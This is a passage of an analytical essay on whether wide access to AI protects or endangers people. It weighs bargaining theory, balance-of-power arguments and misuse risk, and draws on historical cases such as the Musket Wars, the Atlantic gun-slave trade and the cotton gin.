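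Suppose a factory's noise does 3 units of harm a year to each of 1,000 neighbours, and quieter machinery costs 2,000 a year to use. The neighbours lose 3,000 in total, so they would gain by paying for the machinery. But if finding one another, haggling and signing costs each of them 2, the total cost rises to 4,000 and the noise continues. If AI agents did the haggling for 0.05 each, the total would fall to 2,050 and the neighbours would be 950 better off together. Some of the infrastructure for such deals is already being built. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a plan for AI agents to pay one another, post deposits and resolve disputes without a central intermediary, though Buterin proposed it for commerce rather than peacemaking.

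The best criticism of this view comes from a paper that predates the technology, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It asks why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Fearon points to two main obstacles rather than to the effort of bargaining. Each side has private information that it has reason to misrepresent, and neither can be sure the other will keep its word. Fast, tireless agents remove neither obstacle. A neighbour still gains by having his agent claim that the noise hardly bothers him, so that the others pay. And a country whose power is growing can sign a fair treaty one year and break it the next.

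Deposits help with the second obstacle, as long as the deposit is worth more than the gain from cheating. The idea is therefore promising for noise and fishing rights, but much less so for a contest over who will control a country. Bargaining also depends on the rights people already have. The neighbours pay for quiet only because the factory is allowed to be noisy. If they had a legal right to quiet, they could make the factory pay them instead. People with neither rights nor money would have nothing to offer the factory.

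### Ball's balance of power

In his September 2026 essay, Dean Ball accepts the central premise of the disempowerment argument, that power has always depended on human labour and may soon stop depending on it. But he rejects the most radical form of decentralisation.

His model for a remedy is the American constitution. The founders set one ambition against another so that none could dominate, rather than scattering power as widely as possible. They borrowed the language of Newton's physics, with its orbits and spheres, and their system kept some centers of power, as a solar system has a sun and planets. By that standard, a society has gone wrong if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people, or if individuals have no real control over the tools they need to be free.

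Ball would therefore reserve collective restrictions for a small class of serious risks and have the law favour individuals and small organisations wherever possible. He would require that AI actions that could injure bystanders or damage their property be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but would protect anonymous use in many other settings. He also cites the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that some dangers don't begin with a malicious human, and that wider access to AI won't remove them.

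This position is more careful than OpenAI's in 2015, but it leaves open what else would give ordinary people power against companies and states if rulers no longer needed human labour. Ball's principles describe the result he wants better than they describe what would bring it about. He presents them as the start of a research programme and admits that they are in tension with one another. He also works for one of the companies that a real balance of power would have to restrain.

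### When rivalry protects bystanders

Competition among holders can plainly help other people. Shops compete for customers, and small countries have survived by playing great powers off against each other. It works reliably only under three conditions:

- Defence is cheaper than attack, so that a holder who tries to seize more than its share usually fails.
- The holders are roughly equal, so that none can ignore the rest.
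- Bystanders can switch from one holder to another, or get the technology themselves.

Each condition can fail while the others hold, and the third is the easiest to overlook. Suppose three companies each control 10 units of computing power, and each unit used for defence can stop two units of attack. Any company can fend off the other two, since its 10 units stop all 20 of theirs. The first two conditions hold. Small businesses need AI protection against hackers, which is worth 20 a year to each of them and costs a company 4 to supply. How much the businesses benefit depends on whether they can leave the company that protects them.

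| Switching to another company | Highest price a company can charge | What the business keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Just over 4 | Almost 16 |
| Costs 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Impossible | 20 | 0 |

In the middle row, a business that looks one year ahead will pay up to 10, because moving would cost it 6 plus the rival's price of 4. In the last row, the businesses gain nothing, perhaps because the companies have divided the country between them. The companies are still evenly matched and safe from one another, but their safety makes things worse for the businesses, because no company can force its way into another's territory to offer a better price.

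According to ForkLog, Buterin argues that online platforms make much of their money by controlling the interface people use, and that compatible alternatives weaken their hold. In the example, a rule requiring companies to let customers take their data and settings with them might cut the switching cost from 6 to 1 and the highest price from 10 to 5.

Even customers who are free to leave will only punish harms they can see. Nielsen contrasts airliners with refrigerators. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, crashed three times in its first year, and its sales never recovered. Rival manufacturers learned from the crashes and built safer aircraft. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so makers switched to chemicals called CFCs. Competition again made the product safer for its buyers. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which protects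 everyone's skin from the sun. No buyer had a reason to choose a different refrigerator to protect strangers, and it took decades of research and an international treaty to deal with the damage.

The other two conditions are no easier to meet. Cotra doubted that anyone could keep AI companies evenly matched with any precision. Getting the technology independently helps less if open-weight models are behind the best closed ones, and the order in which people get it can be decisive, as it was in New Zealand's Musket Wars, when some Māori groups got muskets before others. Nobody can promise that defence will be easier than attack in every field, and one exception may be enough to cause serious harm.

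### Arming the few who mean harm

Nielsen worries most about such exceptions. He fears that someone will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions for catastrophe that a small group could follow, like the easily made nuclear bomb that Bostrom imagined. None is known today, but he thinks someone will probably find one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. In the 1980s and 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

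Unlike the harm in the argument about competition, this harm comes from people who want it, and it could happen without any rivalry. Aligned AI doesn't prevent it, because an obedient system would obey the cult. Nielsen thinks the important question is how much power a system gives to whoever directs it, whether a person or the system itself.

The risk grows with the number of holders, even if nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of trying to use such a recipe, independently of the others, and that every attempt succeeds. With 100 holders, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 0.1%. With 100,000, it is about 63%. The many can restrain the few, as Altman expects, only if they have some means of stopping an attack. If defences stopped 99 attempts in every 100, the 63% would fall to about 1%, which is the best case for Buterin's programme.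 Nielsen fears that some recipes may be "dominant", meaning that defences have little effect on them. The only protection against those would be to avoid the research that leads to them, and wide access would make that harder.

Nielsen acknowledges that violence between individuals has gradually fallen over the past four centuries, even as individuals have gained a great deal of power. He credits better cooperation, stronger shared norms and growing empathy. If these continue to improve, the chance that any one holder of the technology tries to do harm could keep falling. But this trend arose while even the worst individual could kill only a small part of humanity, so societies could survive the occasional exception and learn from it. A recipe for ruin would remove that chance to recover and learn.

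## What happened to societies that lacked a powerful technology

Long before AI, guns gave some societies a large advantage over their neighbours, and historians have recorded much of what followed. To compare the cases, it helps to ask who adopted the technology first, what their neighbours then had to do, who bore the loss, and whether somebody intended the harm or rivalry forced it.

### Muskets reach New Zealand

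Ngāpuhi, an iwi (tribe) in the far north of New Zealand, were the first Māori to get muskets in large numbers. They lived around the Bay of Islands, the port that European ships visited most. This gave them a near monopoly on the trade in firearms, according to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022).

When Ngāpuhi first tried to use muskets in a tribal battle, in about 1807, another iwi, Ngāti Whātua, ambushed and beat them using only traditional hand weapons. The early guns were unreliable and slow to reload. Two brothers of the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika died in the battle.

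Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets. In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Basil Keane's *Musket wars* (2012), an article in the encyclopedia Te Ara. European observers that year estimated that Ngāpuhi at the Bay of Islands had about 500 muskets. In 1821 Hongi returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with at least 300 more, many of them bought with gifts he had received in England. At the 1820 price, 300 muskets would have cost a rival iwi 60,000 baskets of potatoes or up to 4,500 pigs.

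Hongi defeated Ngāti Pāoa in what is now Auckland that same year, Ngāti Maru and the Waikato tribes in 1822, and Te Arawa at Lake Rotorua in 1823. He won some of these battles because his opponents panicked. They had never faced muskets but had heard terrifying stories about them.

The neighbours responded much as the argument from competition predicts. Threatened tribes "had no choice but to buy their own guns and launch their own campaigns", according to NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history website. They grew surplus potatoes, raised pigs and prepared flax to pay for the guns. Te Papa, the national museum, says Ngāpuhi also took growing numbers of captives in war and put them to work producing goods to trade for muskets.

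The fighting spread from tribe to tribe. The Waikato tribes, whom Hongi had beaten in 1822, got muskets of their own and invaded Taranaki in 1826, driving several groups south. Waikato had earlier expelled Ngāti Toa from their home at Kāwhia, and some of the groups from Taranaki now joined Ngāti Toa in a confederation that attacked Ngāi Tahu in the South Island. In 1835 two iwi that had left Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the Chatham Islands, far out in the Pacific. The Moriori who lived there had given up war and had done nothing to provoke an attack. The invaders killed perhaps 10% to 15% of them and enslaved the survivors. Between them, the peoples in these wars met all four fates in Schmookler's parable.

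### Deaths, captives and lost land

Keane estimates that around 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes, and Bentley's *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (1997) gives the same figure. Other estimates go up to 40,000, and some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000. The historian Angela Ballara considers the early claims much too high. She found that writers had inflated the death toll at Kaiapoi from between 300 and 500 to more than 1,400, and at Te Totara from 60 to 1,000. Missionaries had a reason to exaggerate, since stories of slaughter brought them support at home. Some large totals may also include more than deaths. The figure of over 60,000 in the Army Museum's *The Musket Wars and the New Zealand Wars* covers people killed, enslaved or displaced.

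Even the lower estimate is a terrible loss for a population of about 100,000. New Zealand lost 18,000 people in the First World War, when its population was more than a million.

Muskets were far from the only cause of the fall in the Māori population, as disease killed far more people than war did. Te Ara's *Early population estimates* puts Māori deaths from all causes between 1810 and 1840 at about 4,000 a year, of which warfare caused perhaps 700, directly or indirectly. That is 17.5% of the deaths, or 21,000 over thirty years, which agrees well with Keane's total.

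The loss of land may have mattered as much as the deaths. Bentley counts forty major migrations. Some people who fled came back when the danger passed, and Ballara warns that Europeans often mistook temporary flight for permanent ruin. But the wars redrew many tribal boundaries, and the Native Land Court later ruled that the boundaries of 1840 applied. A tribe that lost its land in 1825 could have caught up in muskets by 1835 without getting the land back. This strongly supports premise 6, the claim that losers cannot easily recover what they lost.

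### Whether the spread of muskets protected people

People who think wide access to a technology protects everyone can point to how the wars ended. There were no more easy victories once every tribe had muskets, according to NZHistory. By 1831 Ngāti Toa and their allies had conquered much of the South Island, but Ngāi Tahu then had muskets too and were much harder to fight. Hepburn-Roper counted over 18,000 muskets reaching New Zealand during the 1830s, about one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840. Many must have been replacements, though, because traders sold poor guns that soon wore out.

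The trouble came while muskets were still spreading. Suppose ten tribes live within reach of one another, and any tribe with muskets can attack any tribe without them. The number of possible one-sided wars is the number of armed tribes multiplied by the number of unarmed ones.

| Tribes with muskets | Possible one-sided wars | Possible attackers of each unarmed tribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
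| 3 | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | none left unarmed |

The overall danger grows until half the tribes have muskets, then falls, but the danger to a tribe without muskets keeps growing. The table simplifies a great deal, because real tribes were not all within reach of one another and a few bad muskets didn't make a tribe strong. It still shows why the spread of a weapon can be a disaster for twenty years and a protection afterwards. A faster spread would have shortened the dangerous period, and arming every tribe in the same year might have prevented much of the danger.

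Better defence also helped. Māori redesigned the pā, or fortified village, for musket fighting. A light outer fence slowed attackers at close range while defenders fired from a trench through an inner fence. Later builders angled the defences so they could shoot along the line of attackers, and hung bundles of green flax to soften the impact of musket balls. These changes favoured defenders, which is what Buterin hopes to achieve by speeding up defensive technology.

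Equal weapons alone do not explain the peace. Hongi died in 1828, and no later Ngāpuhi leader could raise such large forces. Campaigns also took farmers and fishermen away from their work. One Ngāpuhi expedition in 1823 had 3,000 warriors, but Hongi's next, in 1825, had only 350. Disease was killing people everywhere, and some historians credit Christian missionaries for the peace. All this happened at about the same time as muskets spread, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

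A few groups found protection without matching their enemies' weapons. Ngāti Kahungunu were lucky to gain the help of Te Wera Hauraki, a Ngāpuhi chief. After fighting several battles on the east coast, he made peace with them and settled at Māhia, where he helped to defend them.

### Custom, potatoes and muskets

Ballara argues in *Taua* that most of the wars would have happened without muskets, although muskets made the fighting more destructive. War was an established way for Māori groups to answer an offence when peacemaking failed, and many of these wars settled old quarrels. Ngāpuhi, for example, eventually avenged their defeat of 1807. Ballara and the historian James Belich also point to the potato, which freed men for long campaigns. Rituals required men to grow the traditional crop, the sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also produced more food on the same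 land.

Reviewing Ballara's *Taua* in *New Zealand Books*, Rawiri Taonui admired the book but thought it might underrate the effect of a weapon that only one side had. Māori would hardly have paid such high prices for muskets, he observes, if the guns had made little difference. Both can be right, since custom explains why Ngāpuhi wanted to fight Ngāti Whātua, and unequal weapons help to explain why so many of their victims, including people with no old quarrel to settle, lost so badly. The Moriori are the hardest case for Ballara to explain, because they had no part in the earlier feuds between mainland tribes.

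Fear and ambition are also hard to separate. Some communities in the Bay of Islands first bought muskets to defend themselves against Hongi's kin group, which looks like a security dilemma. Hongi's raids of the early 1820s look much more like aggression, though he had reasons that his people would have considered just. Once the raids had begun, even a peaceful tribe further south had good reason to arm.

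Rivals sometimes chose not to use muskets against each other. In 1819 northern and southern Ngāpuhi fought each other with traditional weapons, although both could have used muskets, because they were close relatives and wanted to avoid heavy losses. This was a kind of arms control that depended on kinship rather than on an authority that could punish violations, and it did not extend to distant tribes.

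### Guns and the Atlantic slave trade

In New Zealand, captives worked to pay for guns, while traders in West Africa exchanged captives for guns and gunpowder. Ships carried more than 13 million enslaved Africans away from the continent, and historians still disagree about how much European weapons drove the trade.

The competition began among the sellers. At first the Catholic Church forbade its members to sell firearms to non-Christians, but Protestant traders had no such rule. The Dutch were the first to sell guns in large numbers, and the English followed. The Portuguese, afraid of losing business, then did the same. This is an example of premise 4, since a seller who held back lost trade to those who didn't. The Church's ban had never been meant to protect Africans from enslavement, but it had limited the supply of weapons until competition ended it.

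By the 1690s, coastal states in West Africa were reorganising their armies around the flintlock musket, which was more reliable in the tropics than older guns. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings estimate that 20,000 firearms a year reached Africa in the 1680s and 200,000 a year in the 1780s. Joseph Inikori's estimate for the end of the eighteenth century is higher, at 300,000 to 400,000 a year from all of Europe.

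Communities that feared raiders had reason to want guns, which they could get only by trade. Those with gold or ivory could pay with that. For many others, captives were the goods traders wanted most, so they might have to sell people from other communities to protect their own. They also had to keep buying powder, without which a musket is useless, so owning guns didn't make them independent of their suppliers.

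### Whatley's test

The economist Warren Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, distinguishes four ideas that writers have often mixed together:

- African slave sellers preferred guns and powder as payment.
- Guns helped raiders to capture people and march them to the coast.
- African rulers fought wars for their own political reasons, sold the prisoners, and so attracted more guns.
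- The last two processes fed each other in a cycle that neither side could escape.

He tested them with yearly figures from 1699 to 1807 for the value of the goods that British traders exchanged for slaves, the number of people those goods bought, and the value of the gunpowder that Britain shipped to Africa. He used gunpowder instead of guns because it is more uniform and so easier to measure.

The test depends on timing. If sellers merely liked to be paid in powder, extra powder and extra captives should appear in the same year. If powder helped raiders, the captives should appear later, because raids and long marches take time. Whatley first found that the three series kept a stable relationship over the century. When powder shipments rose above the level this relationship predicted, slave exports increased the following year. Larger slave exports in turn attracted more powder for another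 two or three years. These results support the idea of a cycle.

To check that gunpowder was special, he ran the same test on 17 harmless British goods, and the result for powder held up. He also looked at spare capacity in Britain's powder mills, because when the mills could make more than their British customers needed, powder might flow to Africa for reasons unrelated to African wars. An earlier draft, *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade*, describes British traders dumping surplus powder on Africa when the army and navy did not want it. This second check gave similar results.

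Spare capacity tends to appear in peacetime, when the Atlantic is also safer for slave ships, so slave exports could rise even if the powder had no effect. That check works only if the model controls for the safer shipping.

The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. Whatley reports that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over a five-year cycle. If that held generally, two such increases would more than double the trade. British shipments to Africa grew from about 54,000 pounds of gunpowder in 1698 to an average of a million pounds a year in the three decades before Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. At Whatley's rate, that growth would have removed many times the continent's population, so the estimate cannot apply to every increase in gunpowder.

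Other historians doubt that guns were so important. John Thornton and John Fage stress that slavery and slave trading existed in Africa before Europeans came, and Philip Curtin argued that many captives were taken in wars that states fought with each other for other reasons. The ruler of Asante, in present-day Ghana, said that he did not make war "to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief", but that the people of a king he defeated became his. Guns were also useful for hunting and for defence, especially behind walls. Whatley accepts that the overall effect of guns was uncertain until somebody measured it. His figures cover the whole coast, so they can't show whether a particular kingdom attacked because it had guns or bought guns because it feared attack.

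There is much less doubt about intent. Raiders meant to enslave people, and European traders meant to buy them. Gunpowder makers in Britain may not have wished harm on anyone in Africa, but several of their mills existed to serve this trade, and slave traders owned shares in them. In Bentham's terms, the makers intended the harm at least obliquely.

### Hoffman's tournament

Europeans sold guns to others partly because their own wars had made them so good at producing guns. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) notes that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. He asks why Europe pulled ahead even though China, Japan, India and the Ottoman Empire also had gunpowder, which China invented.

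His answer is a model of war as a tournament. Two rulers consider fighting over a prize, such as a province or the glory of winning. To compete, each must pay a fixed cost for an army and a tax system. Each then decides how much force to raise, and his chance of winning equals his share of the total force.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, and each ruler pays a fixed cost of 10 to fight, plus 1 for each unit of force he raises. If his rival raises 25 units, a ruler who raises *z* units expects to gain 100*z*/(*z* + 25) − *z*, before the fixed cost. This is highest when *z* is also 25. Both rulers therefore raise 25 units, each wins half the time, and each expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10, or 15. Together they spend 70 fighting over a prize worth 100. If they had divided it equally in peace, each would have gained 50.

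Suppose the second ruler is bad at collecting taxes, and force costs him 3 a unit. If both fought, he would raise only 6.25 units to the stronger ruler's 18.75. He would win a quarter of the time, so his expected winnings would be 25. Subtracting the 18.75 he spent on force leaves 6.25, which doesn't cover the fixed cost. He stays out, and the stronger ruler takes the prize without a battle. In general, if *P* is the prize, *b* the fixed cost, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ the cost of a unit of force to the stronger and weaker ruler, the weaker one fights only when *P* × *c*₁²/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)² is greater than *b*. War is most likely when the prize is large and the rulers are evenly matched.

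Hoffman then assumes that rulers learn by fighting. The more they spend on war, the more chances they have to find better guns, ships or military drill, and rivals copy whatever works. Four conditions make weapons improve quickly: frequent war, heavy spending on it, reliance on gunpowder instead of older methods, and few obstacles to copying an enemy. In his account, only western Europe met all four for centuries. China was usually a single dominant empire, and early guns were of limited use against its most dangerous enemies, nomads on horseback. Indian rulers fought often but had trouble raising taxes.

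People outside Europe had no part in this contest until its winners and losers alike turned the weapons on them. They were bystanders, like those in the two-holder table. The model also suggests that a balance between holders may not keep bystanders safe. Rough equality can stop one holder from dominating the rest, but in Hoffman's tournament it also leads all the contestants to improve their weapons.

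Hoffman's theory explains how European states became able to conquer much better than it explains why they did so. A king of France improved his artillery because he feared or envied the king of Spain. Neither king was forced to send soldiers to Mexico or Bengal, and private adventurers and companies did much of the conquest for profit. Hoffman also knew the outcome when he chose his four conditions. His explanation fits the large regions of the world well, but there are too few of them for a statistical test to rule out rival explanations.

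### Japan catches up

Japan's history fits Hoffman's model and shows that a society can catch up. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long series of civil wars, and Japanese warlords soon made and used them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, the wars stopped and weapons mostly stopped improving.

In 1853 an American naval squadron under Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Over the next few years the United States and several European powers imposed treaties that limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted those countries' citizens from Japanese courts. Many Japanese leaders concluded that a weak country would lose its independence, as much of Asia was. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, a new government abolished the old domains, created a national tax on land, and began conscription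 in 1873. It hired foreign experts and bought foreign ships while learning to build its own. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

Japan had advantages that the victims of Hongi's raids lacked. It was already a unified country with a large population, an old system of government and many people who could read. It also had more time. The Western powers wanted trade more than they wanted to rule Japan, so it had more than forty years between Perry's arrival and the war with China, while the tribes around Auckland had only months. A society's ability to adopt a technology may depend more on how long its rivals leave it alone than on whether anyone will sell it the technology.

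Catching up saved Japan from foreign rule but did not protect its neighbours. In 1876, only 23 years after Perry's first visit, Japan used warships to force an unequal treaty on Korea. It took Taiwan after defeating China, and annexed Korea in 1910. Some of its leaders described this expansion as defence. In 1890 the prime minister, Yamagata Aritomo, told the new parliament that Japan must guard both its borders and a wider "line of advantage", and he had Korea in mind. Even if he sincerely saw this as defence, Japan's expansion ended Korea's independence.

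### Ambition or rivalry

In most of these cases, somebody wanted what the victims had. Hongi wanted revenge and captives, slave traders wanted slaves, and European and Japanese governments wanted territory. These motives are the main weakness in using this history to argue that competition causes harm nobody intends. Someone who thinks ambitious rulers are the greater danger, as Davidson and colleagues do, could cite nearly all the same examples.

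The claim is partly right. Rivalry explains why some people bought weapons they would not otherwise have bought, and why some sellers gave up a restriction they had once kept. It explains why Waikato armed after 1822, and much of Japan's transformation, since Japan's leaders were responding to a threat they had not created. Without the rivalry, each would probably have acted differently. The same cannot be said of Hernán Cortés, who defied his own governor to seek gold and power in Mexico.

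The cases support the other premises more strongly. Whatever started the fighting, a large gap in capability was dangerous when no authority could restrain the stronger side and defeat was hard to undo. Good intentions among most people did little to help. Perhaps, as in Schmookler's parable, ambition usually led to the first attack, and competition then spread the harm to people far away.

In each of these cases someone wanted to dominate, so the history does not show whether competition between holders of a future technology could do such damage if none of them wanted to dominate.

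### Disease, allies and well-known cases

Weapons may also get credit for the effects of disease and political division. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its people before Cortés captured it in 1521. Most of the soldiers on his side were indigenous people from Tlaxcala and other states that hated Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru just as a civil war was ending, after an epidemic had swept through the Inca Empire. A few hundred Europeans with steel and guns would have had a far harder task against healthy, united opponents.

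In West Africa, disease worked against the Europeans. Although their guns were as good as those they carried elsewhere, malaria and yellow fever killed so many of them that for centuries they mostly stayed on the coast and bought captives from African sellers. In the Americas, by contrast, they brought the epidemics with them. But disease can't explain everything either, since Europeans conquered much of India without that advantage.

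A bigger problem is how historians and other writers choose their cases. Suppose there were 100 meetings between a society with much better weapons and one without, and 30 ended in conquest. A writer looking for striking examples might remember 20 of the conquests but only 5 of the 70 meetings that ended in trade, a treaty or nothing much. Conquests would then make up 80% of the writer's list, compared with 30% of all the meetings. The Musket Wars, the slave trade and the fall of the Aztecs are famous because they were catastrophes. Readers can learn from them how a powerful technology leads to disaster, but not how often this happens.

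Large historical databases can reduce this problem. One of them, Seshat, records facts about past societies from many parts of the world over thousands of years, including little-known ones. The complexity scientist Peter Turchin and his colleagues used it in *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022) to study why some societies grew into large states with many levels of government. They compared 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, by checking which ones came before growth. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

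This is better evidence for Schmookler's theory than his own examples, because it doesn't depend on anyone picking dramatic stories. It fits the idea that military competition favours large and powerful states. But the same pattern would appear if a conqueror took over his neighbours, if frightened towns united against him, or if something the researchers did not measure encouraged both cavalry and government. The database can show that large states arose after the new weapons appeared, but it contains little evidence of what anyone intended or how people fared in the small societies those states replaced, many of which left no written records.

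## Who gained and who lost inside societies that adopted new technology

Societies that adopted a powerful technology early often did well against their neighbours, but many people inside them did badly. Some became poorer or less free while total output rose. These cases help test the idea behind gradual disempowerment, that ordinary people have power because others need them.

### The cotton gin

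Workers had to remove the seeds from cotton before spinning it. In the kind grown across most of the American South, the seeds cling to the fibre, and a worker cleaning it by hand managed only a pound or two a day. In 1793 Eli Whitney built a cotton gin with wire teeth that pulled the fibre through slits too narrow for the seeds. One machine could clean up to 50 pounds a day, according to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004).

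Enslaved people did most of the cleaning, but a machine that replaced this work could still strengthen slavery by increasing the demand for field labour. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pound of cotton takes a fifth of a day to grow and pick, and a full day to clean by hand. A planter who produces 1,000 pounds needs 1,200 days of labour. With a gin, cleaning takes only 20 days, and the total falls to 220. But cotton is now much cheaper to produce, so planters can sell far more of it. If this planter grows twenty times as much, he needs 4,400 days of labour, nearly all of it in the fields.

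American planters increased production even faster than that. The table combines Lewis Gray's figures for 1790 and 1810, from Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*, with the 1860 figure in UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)* (2021) and the census totals in Prologue Magazine.

| Year | Cotton produced (bales) | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
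| 1790 | 3,135 | 697,624 |
| 1810 | 177,638 | 1,191,362 |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | nearly 4 million |

The last column is weak evidence of the gin's effect by itself, although writers often cite it as proof. The enslaved population grew less than sixfold between 1790 and 1860, while the whole American population grew about eightfold. Prices are better evidence. In *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, Olmstead and Rhode (2008) report that the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9% a year from 1804 to 1860, nearly tripling. The enslaved population grew by 2.4% a year over the same period. A growing supply would normally push the price down, so planters' demand for enslaved workers must have risen greatly.

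Being in demand gave enslaved people no power over their owners and made many of their lives worse. Between 1790 and 1860, planters moved or sold more than a million of them from the Upper South to the Lower South, breaking up families and communities, according to Macmillan's *Forced Slave Migration to the Lower South, 1790–1860*. Using the records of 142 plantations, Olmstead and Rhode found that the average amount of cotton each person picked in a day quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of the increase to better varieties of cotton, while the historian Edward Baptist attributes it to systematic whipping. On either account, the gain went to the owners, because enslaved people could not ask for more pay or look for another employer as free workers could.

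*The Disaster of Innovation* grants that the cotton gin spared some people the painful job of cleaning cotton by hand, but judges it a disaster for enslaved people as a whole. The gin also harmed people who had no part in growing cotton. In the 1830s the American government forced the Cherokee, Choctaw and other nations off land that planters wanted. At least 60,000 people went west and more than 8,000 died on the way, according to the Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies*.

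### What Whitney hoped for

People who use the cotton gin as a warning about AI often add that Whitney hoped to reduce slavery. Prologue Magazine repeats the claim but gives no source for it. Whitney described the invention to his father in a letter of 11 September 1793, soon after building it. He wrote that one man and a horse would do more than fifty men could with the old machines, "without throwing any class of People out of business". He added that people expected him to make a fortune and that he would not give up his rights for ten thousand dollars. The letter doesn't mention any hope of ending slavery, even in the fuller copy in Chronicles of America's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin*. He may have held such a hope without telling his father, but judging by the letter, profit seems a much likelier motive.

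Whitney's importance is also in doubt. In Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War*, the historian Ariel Ron traces much of the legend to a patent lawsuit. To win the court's sympathy, Whitney's partner argued that cotton could never have succeeded in much of the South without their machine, and the judge largely accepted this. Ron points out that older roller gins stayed in wide use into the 1820s. He thinks demand from Britain's mechanised mills did far more to expand cotton growing than any particular gin. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the machine brought 10 to 25 years of progress at once, measured by how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Without Whitney, much the same boom would probably have come a little later.

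Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that the cotton boom did not have to involve slavery, because farmers could grow cotton efficiently on any scale, unlike sugar, and free families would have settled much of the same land. Early planters used enslaved labour for cotton because they already owned people and needed a new crop. After emancipation, white farmers in the hill country supplied much of the new cotton, and by the 1880s the price in Liverpool had returned to its level before the Civil War. If Wright is correct, the cotton gin raised the profits from whatever system of labour the South already had. It could therefore strengthen slavery without anyone intending it to, although the planters did intend to keep people enslaved.

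### The handloom weavers

Much of the South's cotton went to Britain, where machines changed the lives of free workers. Spinning was mechanized first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Cheap yarn created plenty of work for weavers, who made cloth on handlooms at home, and many former spinners took up weaving. The two decades before 1800 were a golden age for handloom weavers.

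Factory owners then began to use power looms. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that one power loom could make more cloth than 10 to 20 people weaving by hand. Average pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that their real wages more than halved over those years. Meanwhile, the cotton industry grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to at least 7% by 1813.

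Wages can fall while output rises because an employer pays for what one more worker would add, which may be much less than the average worker produces. Suppose a handloom weaver makes 10 yards of cloth a week at 24 pence a yard and so earns 240 pence. A factory worker with a power loom makes 100 yards. Competition from factories then cuts the rate for weaving to 10 pence a yard. The handloom weaver works as hard and as well as before but now earns 100 pence. The factory takes in 1,000 pence for each worker's cloth and pays the worker perhaps 120, half what the handloom weaver used to earn. The rest goes to machines, other costs and profit.

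The power loom explains only part of the collapse. In his 1835 history of the industry, Edward Baines estimated that Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, when weavers' pay was already falling. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so the good years had drawn in too many people. The looms then kept pay from recovering.

Weavers could legally leave, but many had nowhere better to go. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which Acemoglu and Johnson direct, notes that no other industry was booming in Lancashire, where many weavers lived. The factories hired too few people in the first two decades of the nineteenth century, and many weavers hated the long hours, the dangerous conditions and the loss of control over their own time. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833.

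They could do little politically either. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and cavalry charged into the crowd, killing up to 18. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his best-known book admitting that he had changed his mind.

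### Output and wages across Britain

The ruin of one trade doesn't show that most workers lost. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker across Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

Compounding the growth of the two periods gives a rise from 1780 to 1900 of about 177% in output per worker and about 150% in wages. Workers shared fairly well in the growth if only those two years are compared, but a labourer who started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old before wages rose much.

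Historians have argued about these wages for generations, partly because the result depends on which prices and workers they include. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein, whose wage figures Allen used, found in 1998 that working-class living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Wage figures also leave out the smoke, disease and crowding of the new towns. But England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and Britain spent more than twenty of those years at war with France, so wages might well have fallen without industry. There is a good case that most workers gained little for decades, but this doesn't show that industry made them poorer.

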